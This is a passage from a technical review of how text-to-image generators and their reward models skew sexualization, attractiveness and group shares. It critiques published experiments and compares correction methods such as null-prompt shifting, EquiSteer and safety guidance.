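Counting how often each group appears in a generator's pictures doesn't measure how those people look. A generator could keep women at 25% of its engineers and still make them younger, more glamorous or less clothed. When the prompt doesn't ask for those attributes, they are also skewed associations, and reward models can push pictures towards them.

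### Explicit pictures of women and men

The best evidence on sexualization comes from the noise-optimization experiments by Abdel Magid and colleagues. Their 504 possible prompts came in matched versions that differed only in the person named, such as a full-body photo of a Black man or a Black woman riding a bike. They made images with the same three one-step generators as in their racial tests, then adjusted the starting noise to raise one learned reward at a time. The five rewards were PickScore, HPS, ImageReward, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt.

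With PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as explicit rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. These two measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the result more convincing. The published examples include lost clothing, sexualized poses and nudity.

The 19 and 7 points are increases over the initial rates. If the classifier had initially flagged 5% of the women and 2% of the men, it would flag 24% and 9% afterwards. The classifier also flags anything above "neutral", so many of the new cases may be mild.

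The size of the effect depends on both the reward and the generator. PickScore had the largest effect overall, increasing flagged pictures by as much as 25 points on PixArt-α. On SD-Turbo, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor produced gender gaps in flagged pictures similar to PickScore's.

If a generator readily makes pictures of undressed people, any long search through the noise might lead to them, whatever score is being optimized. To check this, Abdel Magid and colleagues added a control score that is not learned from data and depends only on the amount of fine detail in the picture. Optimizing for PickScore raised both measures more than optimizing for the control did, so PickScore's learned preferences probably matter. But Abdel Magid and colleagues give no figures for the control in the text, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from optimization itself.

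The paper also describes the control as rewarding fine detail in the main text but penalizing it in the appendix. Bare skin usually has less fine detail than patterned cloth, so a reward for smoothness might expose skin by itself, while a reward for detail might add clothing. The control may also have changed the pictures less than PickScore did, and a control that barely changes a picture can't remove clothing from it. A better comparison would match the rewards on how much they change the pictures.

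PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, may explain the effect. Pick-a-Pic's users only chose the picture they preferred, while ImageReward's annotators also had to rate harmlessness. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier research that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. They didn't test whether the data caused the effect or tune a generator on PickScore. If revealing pictures of women score higher, tuning should make them more common, but by how much is unknown.

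### Attractive faces and judgments of quality

People's choices can also favor attractive faces in nonsexual images. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people each rank 20 sets of four faces. They told the participants that AI had generated every face, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by fidelity or quality and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, everyone rated the faces for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

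The main analysis compares only the two real photographs in each set. Neither contains generation errors, so someone judging fidelity should have little reason to prefer the more attractive person. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The effect was larger with the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). But participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have rated a face highly because they had just ranked it first.

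Mannering and colleagues then used these choices to simulate a leaderboard. When the generated faces averaged 68 for attractiveness and the real faces 34, the generated faces led by 124 Elo points, or about two wins in three comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, averaging 64 against 54, they led by only 12 points. The match-ups were deliberately lopsided, so the simulation shows that a leaderboard could reward attractive faces, but not how much any existing leaderboard does.

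### What reward models learn from those choices

To test reward models for the same preference, Mannering and colleagues made 16,000 pictures by editing 100 celebrity photographs, strengthening or weakening one of 40 facial attributes at a time. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for four of the five models trained on human preferences, with correlations of 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, where a pointy nose tied with it. For ImageReward, it ranked fourth, at 0.30.

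Attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for the two controls without preference training, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started as CLIP, so they probably acquired their preference for attractiveness from human choices.

An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also change its age, its makeup or the quality of the picture. Unedited photographs avoid that problem, and in two collections of them, HPSv3's scores still had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness. Attractiveness therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

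This preference may help explain why tuning with HPSv2.1 cut men's share of the videos so sharply in the experiment by Cai and colleagues, even though HPSv2.1 scored women only slightly higher than men on average. The highest-scoring pictures matter most in tuning, and if the video model's most conventionally attractive people were mostly women, HPSv2.1 could favor women much more among those pictures than the average gap suggests.

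Attractiveness probably doesn't explain the explicit pictures by itself. HPSv2.1 favors attractive faces about as strongly as PickScore does, but in the sexualization experiment HPS had a smaller overall effect than PickScore. (The two studies may have used different versions of HPS.)

### Asking for an unattractive face

In the tuning experiments by Mannering and colleagues, where faces became younger and more female, predicted attractiveness also rose over the three rounds. The scores varied less between faces, though part of that is an artefact of the scale, which stops at 1. Given the same starting noise, the celebrity-face model often produced White faces after tuning with PickScore where it had produced non-White faces before.

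Noise optimization allows a harder test because the prompt can ask for the opposite of what the reward favors. Mannering and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures per model for "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1. On PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, although the pictures now contradicted the prompt. SDXL-Turbo followed the prompt less well before optimization, and its average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

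The attractiveness predictor was trained on labelled celebrity photographs and matches 81% of the labels, so it reflects the taste of the people who labelled them. Ordinary labelling errors are unlikely to produce a change as large as the one on PixArt-α, and the faces in the published examples clearly change.

In a smaller test on PixArt-α, Mannering and colleagues optimized 100 pictures for each of three prompts, asking for an unattractive face, a face, or an attractive face. After optimization, the faces were highly attractive for all three prompts. Apparent gender changed from male to female in 61 faces and from female to male in 3. A classifier labelled every face White both before and after optimization, so this test couldn't detect a shift towards White faces.

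A reward score can therefore rise while prompt fidelity falls, so a test of stated attributes should include some unflattering ones.

### Removing attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They left the models themselves unchanged and adjusted each score afterwards:

adjusted score = original score + a × predicted attractiveness + b

They chose a and b to minimize

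(original score − adjusted score)² + λ × mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score

Mutual information is zero when a face's attractiveness gives no information about its score. The squared term keeps the adjusted score close to the original, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. If the most attractive faces score on average 0.04 higher than the least attractive, setting a to −0.04 would cancel the difference. The squared term favors a smaller correction, which may be why some correlation remains.

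They fitted the adjustment on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 others. The table gives the average correlation between attractiveness and score across the five generators, and the highest correlation that remained for any single generator.

| Reward model | Average before | Average after | Highest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.11 (Z-Image-Turbo) |
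| HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.10 (Z-Image-Turbo) |
| HPSv3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.11 (LongCat-Image) |
| MPS | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.07 (LongCat-Image and Stable Diffusion 1.5) |

The adjustment weakened the correlation for every pairing of generator and reward model, but Mannering and colleagues didn't tune a generator with the adjusted scores. Tuning one that way would be a harder test, because training could favor faces that people find attractive but the predictor scores as unattractive.

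The correction could also change how often each group appears. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) used a different predictor trained on labels from the same celebrity collection. It scored faces from prompts for women 0.45 standard deviations higher than faces from prompts for men. Subtracting a score like that would lower the rewards for images of women relative to images of men, and tuning on the corrected rewards might make the generator produce more images of men. Counting the groups again after tuning would show whether this happened.

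Another option is to change how people choose, since asking about fidelity reduced the preference for attractive faces. The instructions for ImageReward's annotators put the least emphasis on personal taste, and its scores no longer correlated with attractiveness when a language model wrote a specific caption for each picture. However, optimizing noise for ImageReward turned most non-White people White, so a reward that is less biased towards attractive faces can still have other large biases.

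### How common beautified faces are

Alvero and colleagues show that beautified faces are common in finished generators. They compared 51,300 faces from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026 with about 89,000 photographs of real people. Their prompts asked for people such as a Korean female lawyer and never mentioned attractiveness. On both main automated measures, 24 of the 27 generators scored significantly higher than the photographs.

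They also asked 550 US adults to rate a sample of the faces from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with at least ten rated pictures averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. These ratings are better evidence than the automated scores, which correlated with them at only 0.48 to 0.61 and sometimes showed the opposite trend. Between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney, the gap from the photographs shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in the automated scores but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in the human ratings.

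The increase in attractiveness was also unequal. In the generated images, White faces scored higher than Black faces by 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations on the two main measures, compared with 0.23 and 0.38 in the photographs. The racial gap was therefore larger in the generated images than in this collection of photographs, but this doesn't show that it was larger than in the generators' training data.

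An audit of finished products can't identify which stage is responsible, because the 27 generators differ in training data, filtering, architecture and preference tuning. Photographs of ordinary people also aren't a matched training baseline, since a model trained on advertising and celebrity pictures could make glamorous faces by reproducing its data accurately.

Preference tuning is a plausible cause in many of these products, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. Mannering and colleagues looked up 18 open-weight models on a public leaderboard and found that 10 had preference tuning, 3 did not, and the other 5 were unclear. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is one of the 3 without it, yet in the audit by Alvero and colleagues, its faces scored 1.94 and 1.66 standard deviations above the photographs on the two main measures. The averages for all the generators were 1.23 and 0.94.

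Alvero and colleagues also compared faces generated by StyleGAN2 with FFHQ, the collection of face photographs it was trained on. StyleGAN2 is an older generator that uses neither prompts nor preference data. Its faces scored 0.45 and 0.39 standard deviations higher than the photographs. This result rests on only 211 generated faces, but it suggests that a generator can beautify faces without preference training.

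### Sexualization before preference tuning

PickScore and HPS could also have inherited some sexualized associations from CLIP before they learned anything from human preferences. *Contrastive language-vision AI models pretrained on web-scraped multimodal data exhibit sexual objectification bias* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2023, cited in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, 2025) reported this kind of bias in models like CLIP. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later found that examples of CLIP's social stereotypes also appear in a large dataset used to train such models.

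In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training data directly by training the same text-to-image model on sets of about 8 million pictures, each with a different share of unsafe pictures. The "unsafe" label covers violence and weapons as well as nudity and sexual content. The researchers then gave each model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 designed to draw out unsafe pictures.

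| Unsafe training pictures | Sexual content, all prompts | Nudity, all prompts | Any unsafe content, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.39% | 2.71% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 3.20% | 4.54% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 3.70% | 5.06% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 3.88% | 5.07% | 0.5% |

Training on more unsafe pictures led to more sexual content and nudity in the generated images, and most of the increase came as the share of unsafe pictures rose from 0% to 1.2%. The model still produced some at 0%, which suggests that it could assemble such pictures from harmless ones.

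Friedrich and colleagues describe a 17-fold amplification in the model whose training data was 1.2% unsafe, because 20.6% of its output was unsafe. But nine tenths of the prompts were designed to produce unsafe pictures, so the training set as a whole is the wrong baseline. For ordinary prompts, 0.9% of the output was unsafe, slightly below the share in the training data. That rate is based on only 9 flagged pictures, and the study doesn't separate women from men, so there could still be a skew in who appears undressed.

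Friedrich and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is closer to preference tuning. They took the model trained without unsafe pictures and fine-tuned it on about 3,000 visually appealing pictures that four classifiers had all judged safe. Its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% across all the prompts. Training for looks can therefore increase unsafe output without any explicit examples. The researchers suggest that this happened because the model became more capable and realistic.

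Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, found that prompts about appearance, such as a person with a wide nose or bright blue eyes, could produce explicit pictures. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which is marketed as trained only on safe pictures. Women and non-binary social media users rated 1,200 of the pictures, and 22% contained explicit content. A typical user may see a lower rate, because half of the rated pictures came from descriptions by language models given instructions meant to bypass their refusals.

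Dinkar and colleagues found that prompts with traits people often consider unattractive received higher ratings for explicitness. Beautification and sexualization are therefore worth measuring separately. They say the ratings were higher regardless of gender, but their statistical analysis also found that a trait's effect differed between genders. They didn't compare a generator before and after preference tuning.

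Further training by users may have a much larger effect. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) tested the ten most downloaded models on CivitAI, a site where people share modified generators, with the prompts "woman" and "man". Most of the women were nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. The contrast was stronger than in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, from which most of these models derive. All the models used the same seed and a guidance scale of 6.5, so guidance is unlikely to explain the difference. But one seed is a very small sample, and some users may have trained their models specifically to make erotic images.

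### The missing comparisons

None of these studies compares how often generated images sexualize women and men with how often matching training images do, or tests whether the rate changes with the guidance scale. This part of the question appears not to have been tested directly.

According to the theory of guidance, if the word "woman" makes revealing clothes more likely than they are among people in pictures generated from the null prompt, a higher guidance scale should usually make them even more likely.

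Stable Diffusion 1.5 would suit both tests because its training data is public. A tester could measure explicit content and skin exposure in training pictures whose captions resemble "full body photo of a woman riding a bike", then in pictures generated from that prompt at w = 1 and at several higher guidance scales, and repeat this for men. The model's safety checker would have to be off, since it would hide pictures that should be counted. Any gap between women and men in the training pictures would come from the data, and any widening of that gap as w rises above 1 would come from guidance.

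## Reducing skew during generation without losing the prompt

A correction can be designed either to restore the data's shares, so that guidance adds no skew to what the model learned, or to produce equal shares whatever the data contained. In the earlier invented example of engineers, removing all the guidance bias would raise women's share from 10% back to 22%, which is close to the 25% in the training data but 28 points short of equal shares. Anyone testing a correction should therefore choose the aim before the method. None of the methods below retrains the generator, though a few train a small helper.

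### Using less guidance

The simplest correction is to lower the guidance scale w. This requires no information about groups or occupations, but it can only remove the bias that guidance adds, and the images follow the prompt less closely. Most of the shift happens at low scales, so lowering w from 7.5 to 5 may reduce prompt fidelity while removing very little of the skew.

Keeping the guidance scale but applying it at fewer steps may work better. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality in Diffusion Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2024) proposes using the chosen scale w at intermediate noise levels and w = 1 elsewhere. This also saves time, since the unguided steps don't need a null-prompt prediction.

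In theory, leaving the early, noisiest steps unguided should also reduce skew between groups, because guidance in those steps seems to cause much of the loss of less common kinds of picture. But the published tests measured quality and variety, and nobody appears to have counted how often each group is shown. Leaving these steps unguided could also hurt prompts that specify how many people appear or where they stand, because the coarse layout forms during them.

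Condition-annealed sampling, or CADS, also weakens the prompt early on, by adding random noise to the prompt's numerical form and fading the noise out as the picture takes shape. *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization* (Um and Ye, 2024) tested it on 10,000 everyday captions. The CLIP score barely changed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 31.48 to 31.42, but fell from 31.52 to 31.04 on the distilled model SDXL-Lightning. In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average similarity between pictures from the same prompt fell from 0.616 to 0.549.

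These tests didn't count groups either, and more variety doesn't guarantee more balance. A noisier prompt probably moves the group shares towards those of the null prompt, which would raise the share of women among engineers only if the null prompt yields a larger share of women than "engineer" does. Um and Ye also propose their own method, which adjusts an extra token in the prompt to produce unusual pictures. In some of their examples, it changes a person's age or skin color. But a picture of a man in a strange pose is unusual too, so rarity is an unreliable measure of group shares.

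### Weak guidance

Weak guidance, a method from *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, assigns a gender to each picture and adds a direction for that gender to the prompt's numerical form. In the version that Kim and colleagues rebuilt from the published description, the sampler uses the modified prompt for the first 10% of the steps, then alternates between the modified and original prompts. The guidance formula stays the same, and "weak" doesn't refer to a low w. The method needs a list of groups and a target share for each, but no labelled pictures.

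*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) compared weak guidance with other corrections on eight occupations known for strong gender skew, using 1,000 pictures of each. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, weak guidance reduced the average distance from an even split from 40.3 to 16.7 percentage points. It nearly balanced teachers, at 49.2% men, but nurses were still only 3.9% men. The CLIP score on everyday captions was 26.56, compared with 26.42 for the original model. On Stable Diffusion XL, the average distance fell less, from 38.1 to 24.2 points.

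Kim and colleagues found a much smaller remaining distance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6.6 points, probably because many of the 33 occupations they tested were less skewed. They also found that weak guidance works poorly at low guidance scales. The chosen gender is part of the prompt, so lowering the scale w weakens it along with the rest of the prompt. A user who combines weak guidance with a lower scale could therefore lose the benefits of both.

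### Shifting the null prompt

Stay Fair, the method by Kim and colleagues, aims to keep group shares at their unguided level while w rises. It replaces the null prompt with one adjusted for each occupation:

guided prediction = prompted prediction + (w − 1) × (prompted prediction − shifted null-prompt prediction)

With the ordinary null prompt, this is the usual guidance formula rearranged. At w = 1 the second term disappears, so the shift doesn't affect images generated without guidance.

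The program shifts the null prompt by taking the difference between the text encoder's outputs for "male" and "female", scaling it to a standard length, and adding α times the result to the encoder's output for the null prompt. α sets the direction and size of the shift. Shifting the null prompt towards men reduces guidance's push towards men, because the guidance formula subtracts the null-prompt prediction.

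The simple odds formula shows how much the choice of α matters. Suppose women make up 25% of engineers at w = 1. The table gives their share at w = 3 for different null prompts.

| Women under the shifted null prompt | Women among engineers at w = 3 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 7.7% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 15% | 54% |

When the null prompt has the same share as the unguided occupation, guidance does not exaggerate the skew. If the shift goes too far, it reverses the skew, and the result depends on w again. The last row looks close to balanced at w = 3, but the formula gives 69% women at w = 4.

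On FLUX.2, Stay Fair reduced the average range across guidance scales from 15.9 to 8.4 points. The average distance from an even split fell by 6.7 points, and the CLIP score went from 28.18 to 28.17. CLIP scores also stayed almost the same on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3. This is the best published result for reducing guidance bias without a measurable loss of prompt fidelity. The prompts all left gender open, though, so whether "a female engineer" stays female still needs checking.

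Finding α takes a lot of computation. For each prompt, Kim and colleagues test candidate values at three guidance scales, narrow the range, then check the most promising values at the other scales. If they generated 100 pictures for each value at each scale, testing six values at three scales would take 1,800 pictures for a single prompt.

A cheaper version makes five pictures at the lowest scale and five at the highest, counts the women, and looks up an α that worked for prompts with similar counts. These are the results on Stable Diffusion 3 for prompts left out of the lookup table, in percentage points:

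| Method | Average distance from an even split | Range across scales |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 38.8 | 9.9 |
| Lookup from ten pictures | 35.8 | 8.6 |
| Full search | 34.4 | 7.8 |

The lookup achieves about 60% of the full search's reduction in range. Its weakness is that it relies on a sample of only five pictures. If the true share of women is 30%, the sample will include no women about one time in six, and the table may then give the wrong shift. The table's values can also be too limited, since its largest positive α is 50 and the full search selected 75 for "writer".

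The full search still leaves a large skew. On FLUX.2, the average occupation was 36.0 points from an even split at its worst guidance scale, which is an 86–14 split. Much of this is model bias, which Stay Fair doesn't try to remove. Holding the shares steady would make the pictures less balanced in occupations where guidance brings the shares closer to equal.

A flat curve can also hide guidance bias. The search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts at w = 2.5, so it can find an α that keeps the share steady from 2.5 to 12.5 even if much of the shift happened below 2.5. Comparing the result with w = 1 would reveal this.

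Kim and colleagues tried Stay Fair on models already retrained with other researchers' methods towards equal shares at w = 7.5. For one fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stay Fair cut the range from 19.3 to 9.4 points and left the average distance from an even split at about 14. Training that model on randomly chosen guidance scales instead cut the range only to 12.0 and raised the average distance to 16.5. For a developer who wants equal shares at any scale, retraining the model and then correcting its guidance seems to be the better option.

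Choosing the shift is harder with more than two groups. For race on Stable Diffusion 3, Kim and colleagues used the direction between the group that gained most under guidance and the group that lost most. This reduced the range only from 20.2 to 16.0 points.

Stay Fair also has a version for classifier guidance, which retrains the classifier so its scores are distributed similarly for men and women. On CelebA, this cut the range from 20.6 to 3.5 points for "smiling" and from 39.2 to 12.4 for "blond hair". These larger reductions support the theory behind the method, but text-to-image generators rarely use a separate classifier.

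Perturbed-attention guidance also avoids the null prompt. It steers away from the prediction of a deliberately impaired copy of the network that receives the same prompt. Much of the link between occupation and gender should cancel out because it appears in both predictions. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the range was only 6.4 points, but the CLIP score was 25.38, compared with 27.61 for ordinary guidance. That is a much larger loss than with Stay Fair, so this method makes sense only when following the prompt closely isn't important.

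### Separate weights for separate attributes

Ordinary guidance applies one scale to everything in the prompt. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, divide the attributes into sets and give each its own weight. With two sets, the formula is

guided prediction = null-prompt prediction + w₁ × (prediction from set 1 alone − null-prompt prediction) + w₂ × (prediction from set 2 alone − null-prompt prediction)

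This takes three network runs per step instead of two. It works only with a model that receives its attributes as separate inputs, and someone must decide which attributes belong together.

Xia and colleagues edited existing pictures, changing one attribute at a time. With ordinary guidance, asking for a smile also made one person look older and added glasses. They measured such side effects by how well a classifier could detect each attribute, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When they changed the sex recorded for a chest X-ray, strong ordinary guidance raised the scores of attributes meant to stay the same by 10.7 points. With separate weights, those scores rose by 0.6 points, and the score for the intended change still rose by 7.6.

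This is good evidence that guidance exaggerates attributes nobody asked to change. But it isn't evidence about group shares, because guidance can make men look more obviously male without changing how many pictures show men. Those attributes were also part of the model's input, whereas a prompt for "an engineer" has no separate gender input whose weight a user could reduce.

The formula also assumes that the sets of attributes are independent given the noisy picture. For occupation and gender, this is least plausible at the start of generation, when the picture is almost pure noise. If most engineers in the training data are men, being an engineer still makes a person more likely to be a man at that stage. Xia and colleagues recommend putting strongly linked attributes in the same set, but that would give occupation and gender the same weight again. The method therefore looks more useful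 for controlling attributes stated in the prompt than for correcting skew in those it leaves open.

### Steering towards a chosen group

Methods that aim for equal shares usually choose a group for each picture and push the picture towards it. Fair Diffusion (2023) does this with a second guidance term that moves each picture either towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse, chosen at random. It needs a list of groups but no training.

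In the eight-occupation test by Gaintseva and colleagues, Fair Diffusion and weak guidance were both an average of 16.7 points from an even split. Fair Diffusion did better with nurses, 16.2% of whom were men, but overshot with pilots, 73.9% of whom were women. The CLIP score fell from 26.42 to 26.03. Kim and colleagues found that Fair Diffusion fails at high guidance scales because the prompt's guidance overwhelms the added term. On their 33 occupations, combining Fair Diffusion with a shifted null prompt reduced its average distance from 5.4 to 3.8 points, while the CLIP score fell from 27.33 to 27.20.

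**EquiSteer** changes the network's internal signals and leaves the guidance formula alone. It acts on the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence each region of the picture. Beforehand, the program compares these signals for pairs of prompts with and without an attribute to find a direction for each group. Generation then works as follows:

1. At the first step, a gate measures how strongly the signals point towards any group. If the result is above a threshold, it assumes the prompt already states the attribute and changes nothing.
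2. Otherwise, the program picks a group at random, with equal chances.
3. At every step, it removes the part of the signals that lies along any group's direction, then adds the chosen group's direction at the strength typical of prompts that name that group.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average distance from an even split fell to 5.1 points, men's share of nurses rose from 0.7% to 43.2%, and the CLIP score rose slightly, to 26.63. That score was measured on everyday captions, so it is weak evidence of whether a corrected picture of a pilot still looks like a pilot. The test on prompts that state a gender is more useful. About 99% of pictures kept the stated gender with the gate, but without it only about 73% of pictures from "male" prompts showed men.

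The size of the gain is less certain, because other results in the same paper are much worse. All of these use the same kind of prompt and the recommended threshold, and give the average distance from an even split in percentage points:

| Test | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, main results | 40.3 | 38.1 | 47.3 |
| EquiSteer, main results | 5.1 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
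| EquiSteer, threshold test | 25.3 | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| EquiSteer, labelling test with CLIP | – | 23.9 | 14.6 |
| EquiSteer, labelling test with GPT-4o | – | 24.3 | 14.6 |

The extra tests used about 100 pictures per occupation. At that sample size, a perfectly balanced generator would score about 4 points by chance, so sampling error can't explain a rise from 5.1 to 25.3. Labelling error can't explain it either, since CLIP and GPT-4o nearly agree on gender. Gaintseva and colleagues don't explain the difference. EquiSteer reduced gender skew in all these tests, but anyone adopting it should expect a result closer to the lower rows.

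They also had two people label 50 pictures from each model before and after the correction, drawn from all eight occupations. The share of women moved further from half on both models, falling from 42% to 39% on Stable Diffusion XL and from 36% to 24% on SANA. But pooling the occupations lets opposite skews cancel out, so Stable Diffusion XL's 42% looks fairly balanced even though its occupations were, on average, 38 points from an even split.

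The SANA figure is still a reason for caution. The sample had 12 women in 50 pictures, which gives a 95% interval of about 13% to 38% for the pooled share of women. That share would be about half if every occupation were balanced. The average distance from an even split across occupations can't be smaller than the pooled distance, so this sample suggests a remaining gap of at least 12 points. That fits the 14.6 points in the labelling test better than the 9.7 in the main results.

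The human labels show that racial balance clearly improved. The share of pictures showing White people fell from 68% to 16% on Stable Diffusion XL and from 66% to 15% on SANA, where an equal share would be 20%. Every other group on SANA reached at least 14%. CLIP would have measured this change poorly, because compared with GPT-4o's labels, it recognized only 26% of the White people in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 5% of those in SANA's.

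Long prompts tend to trigger the gate even when they leave gender open, so EquiSteer leaves more of them uncorrected. Raising the threshold fixes some of these cases, but at double the recommended threshold, SANA kept the stated gender in only 56% of "male" prompts and 59% of "female" ones. Prompts with two people are also difficult, because a single gate applies to the whole picture.

**Optimizing the prompt's numerical form** takes more computation. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) estimate the finished picture partway through generation, use CLIP to compare it with a target such as "a male person", and adjust the prompt's numbers to bring the two closer. The objective also rewards similarity to the original prompt and limits how far the numbers can move. They repeat this over a range of steps.

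On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with six occupations, the method reduced the imbalance score from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. The CLIP score went from 29.90 to 30.08 with the gender correction and to 29.49 with the race correction. In a separate test without the term that preserves the prompt, the score was 28.68, so that term seems necessary. A different program labelled the people, which makes the fall in skew more believable. The CLIP scores are weaker evidence, because the method raises CLIP similarity directly and could do so without making the occupation clearer to a human viewer. A better test would have another model answer questions about the uniform or workplace.

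**Debias Anything** (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) can aim for any set of group shares. It trains a small adapter, once per generator and without group labels, to predict from the generator's internal signals how an image-text model would represent the finished picture. A user then describes each group in a sentence and sets its target share. At each generation step, the program divides the pictures in a batch among the groups to meet those shares, matching each picture where possible to the group it already resembles, and steers it towards that group. The program also encourages less typical pictures, because steering alone tends to reduce variety.

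On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the measured distance from the target shares fell from 0.564 to 0.200 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.206 for age and from 0.558 to 0.195 for race. FID improved from 120.1 to between 110.6 and 114.7. But FID compares the pictures with a balanced reference set, so some of the improvement may come from the new mix of people. FID also doesn't test whether the pictures match the prompt.

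Male nurses were still hard to produce, because steering can only produce pictures the generator is able to make. In tests on faces, steering the share with eyeglasses also changed the gender shares, so a tester should also count groups that the correction doesn't target. The method also needs a batch of pictures, so it doesn't suit a service that makes one per request.

Its main advantage is that the same program could either restore the share of women among engineers to 25%, matching the training data, or raise it to 50%. d'Audiffret and colleagues point out that the program could also set a group's share to zero, and that being able to enforce a distribution doesn't settle which distribution is fair.

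### Guiding away from sexual content

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a term that steers away from a written description of unwanted content:

guided prediction = null-prompt prediction + w × (prompted prediction − null-prompt prediction − safety term)

The safety term is a multiple of the difference between the prediction for the unwanted content and the null-prompt prediction. It is zero wherever the picture isn't moving towards that content, so most ordinary pictures should change little. The method requires a description of what to avoid and one extra network run per step, but no labels for the people in the picture.

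Reducing sexual content overall doesn't necessarily remove the skew between women and men. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of the pictures of women and 8% of the pictures of men, and safety guidance cuts these rates to 5% and 2%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 3, but a picture of a woman is still 2.5 times as likely to be flagged as a picture of a man. A tester should report the rates for women and men, along with skin exposure for pictures that pass the classifier.

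If the model associates women with sexual content, steering away from that content could also make pictures less faithful to the prompt, by reducing the number of women or replacing full-body pictures with close-ups. Either change would lower the rate of flagged pictures without making the remaining women less sexualized. Prompts such as "full body photo of a woman swimming" are a good test, because the picture should still show a woman, her whole body and clothes suitable for swimming.

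### Changing the instructions instead

Some newer generators use a language model to process the prompt, and a system prompt tells that model how to process it. Park and colleagues found that these instructions can add stereotypes. Their correction, FairPro, has the language model check each request for likely stereotypes and write new instructions for it. FairPro doesn't change the sampler or the guidance formula.

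Instructing the model to avoid stereotypes is much simpler than steering internal signals and doesn't require finding a numerical direction for each group. But it gives no direct control over shares, such as whether women make up 25% or 50% of the engineers. Park and colleagues report less demographic skew with FairPro, the correction behind the ambiguous fall in CLIP score described earlier.

Such a correction can override the request, as it did in Google's Gemini in February 2024. When asked for German soldiers from 1943, Gemini produced some pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google paused its generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google executive, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.

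The prompt for those soldiers doesn't mention race, so a test that checks only for stated attributes would classify it as open. EquiSteer's published gate tests also use prompts that name or visibly mark the attribute, so they don't show whether the gate would detect one implied by a historical setting. Tests of any equal-shares correction should therefore include both prompts that state an attribute and prompts that imply one, such as by naming a historical group or a role limited to one sex.

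### What to try first

The steps below start with changes that are easy to reverse. Each step needs a before-and-after comparison using the same seeds, a separate check of the shares for each occupation, and a sample labeled by people.

1. **Measure at w = 1 and at the default scale.** If the unguided share is already far from the target, corrections to guidance can't close the gap. Go to step 5.
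2. **Lower w.** Stop at the first scale where the pictures fail more questions about the requested scene or lose more of the stated attributes. If the group share hasn't moved by then, return to the default.
3. **Turn guidance off at the noisiest steps.** Drop this if the shares don't move towards those at w = 1, or if the number and arrangement of people no longer match the prompt.
4. **Shift the null prompt.** Use the full search for a small set of important prompts and the ten-picture version for others. Reject any α that takes the share past its level at w = 1 or makes it swing again at another scale. If the aim was to restore the data's shares and the unguided model matches them, stop here.
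5. **For equal shares, try new instructions where the generator accepts them, then gated steering.** Choose a method that can set exact shares if the target isn't an even split. Stop if the pictures override stated or implied attributes, if another group's share moves, or if human labels don't confirm the improvement.
6. **Treat sexual content separately.** Add safety guidance after settling the group shares, then count the groups again. Reject it if women disappear from the pictures or if the gap between women and men widens.
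7. **Consider retraining if the generator almost never makes the missing group.** If "a male nurse" rarely produces a man even when the prompt says so, stronger steering will probably damage the picture before it fixes the share.
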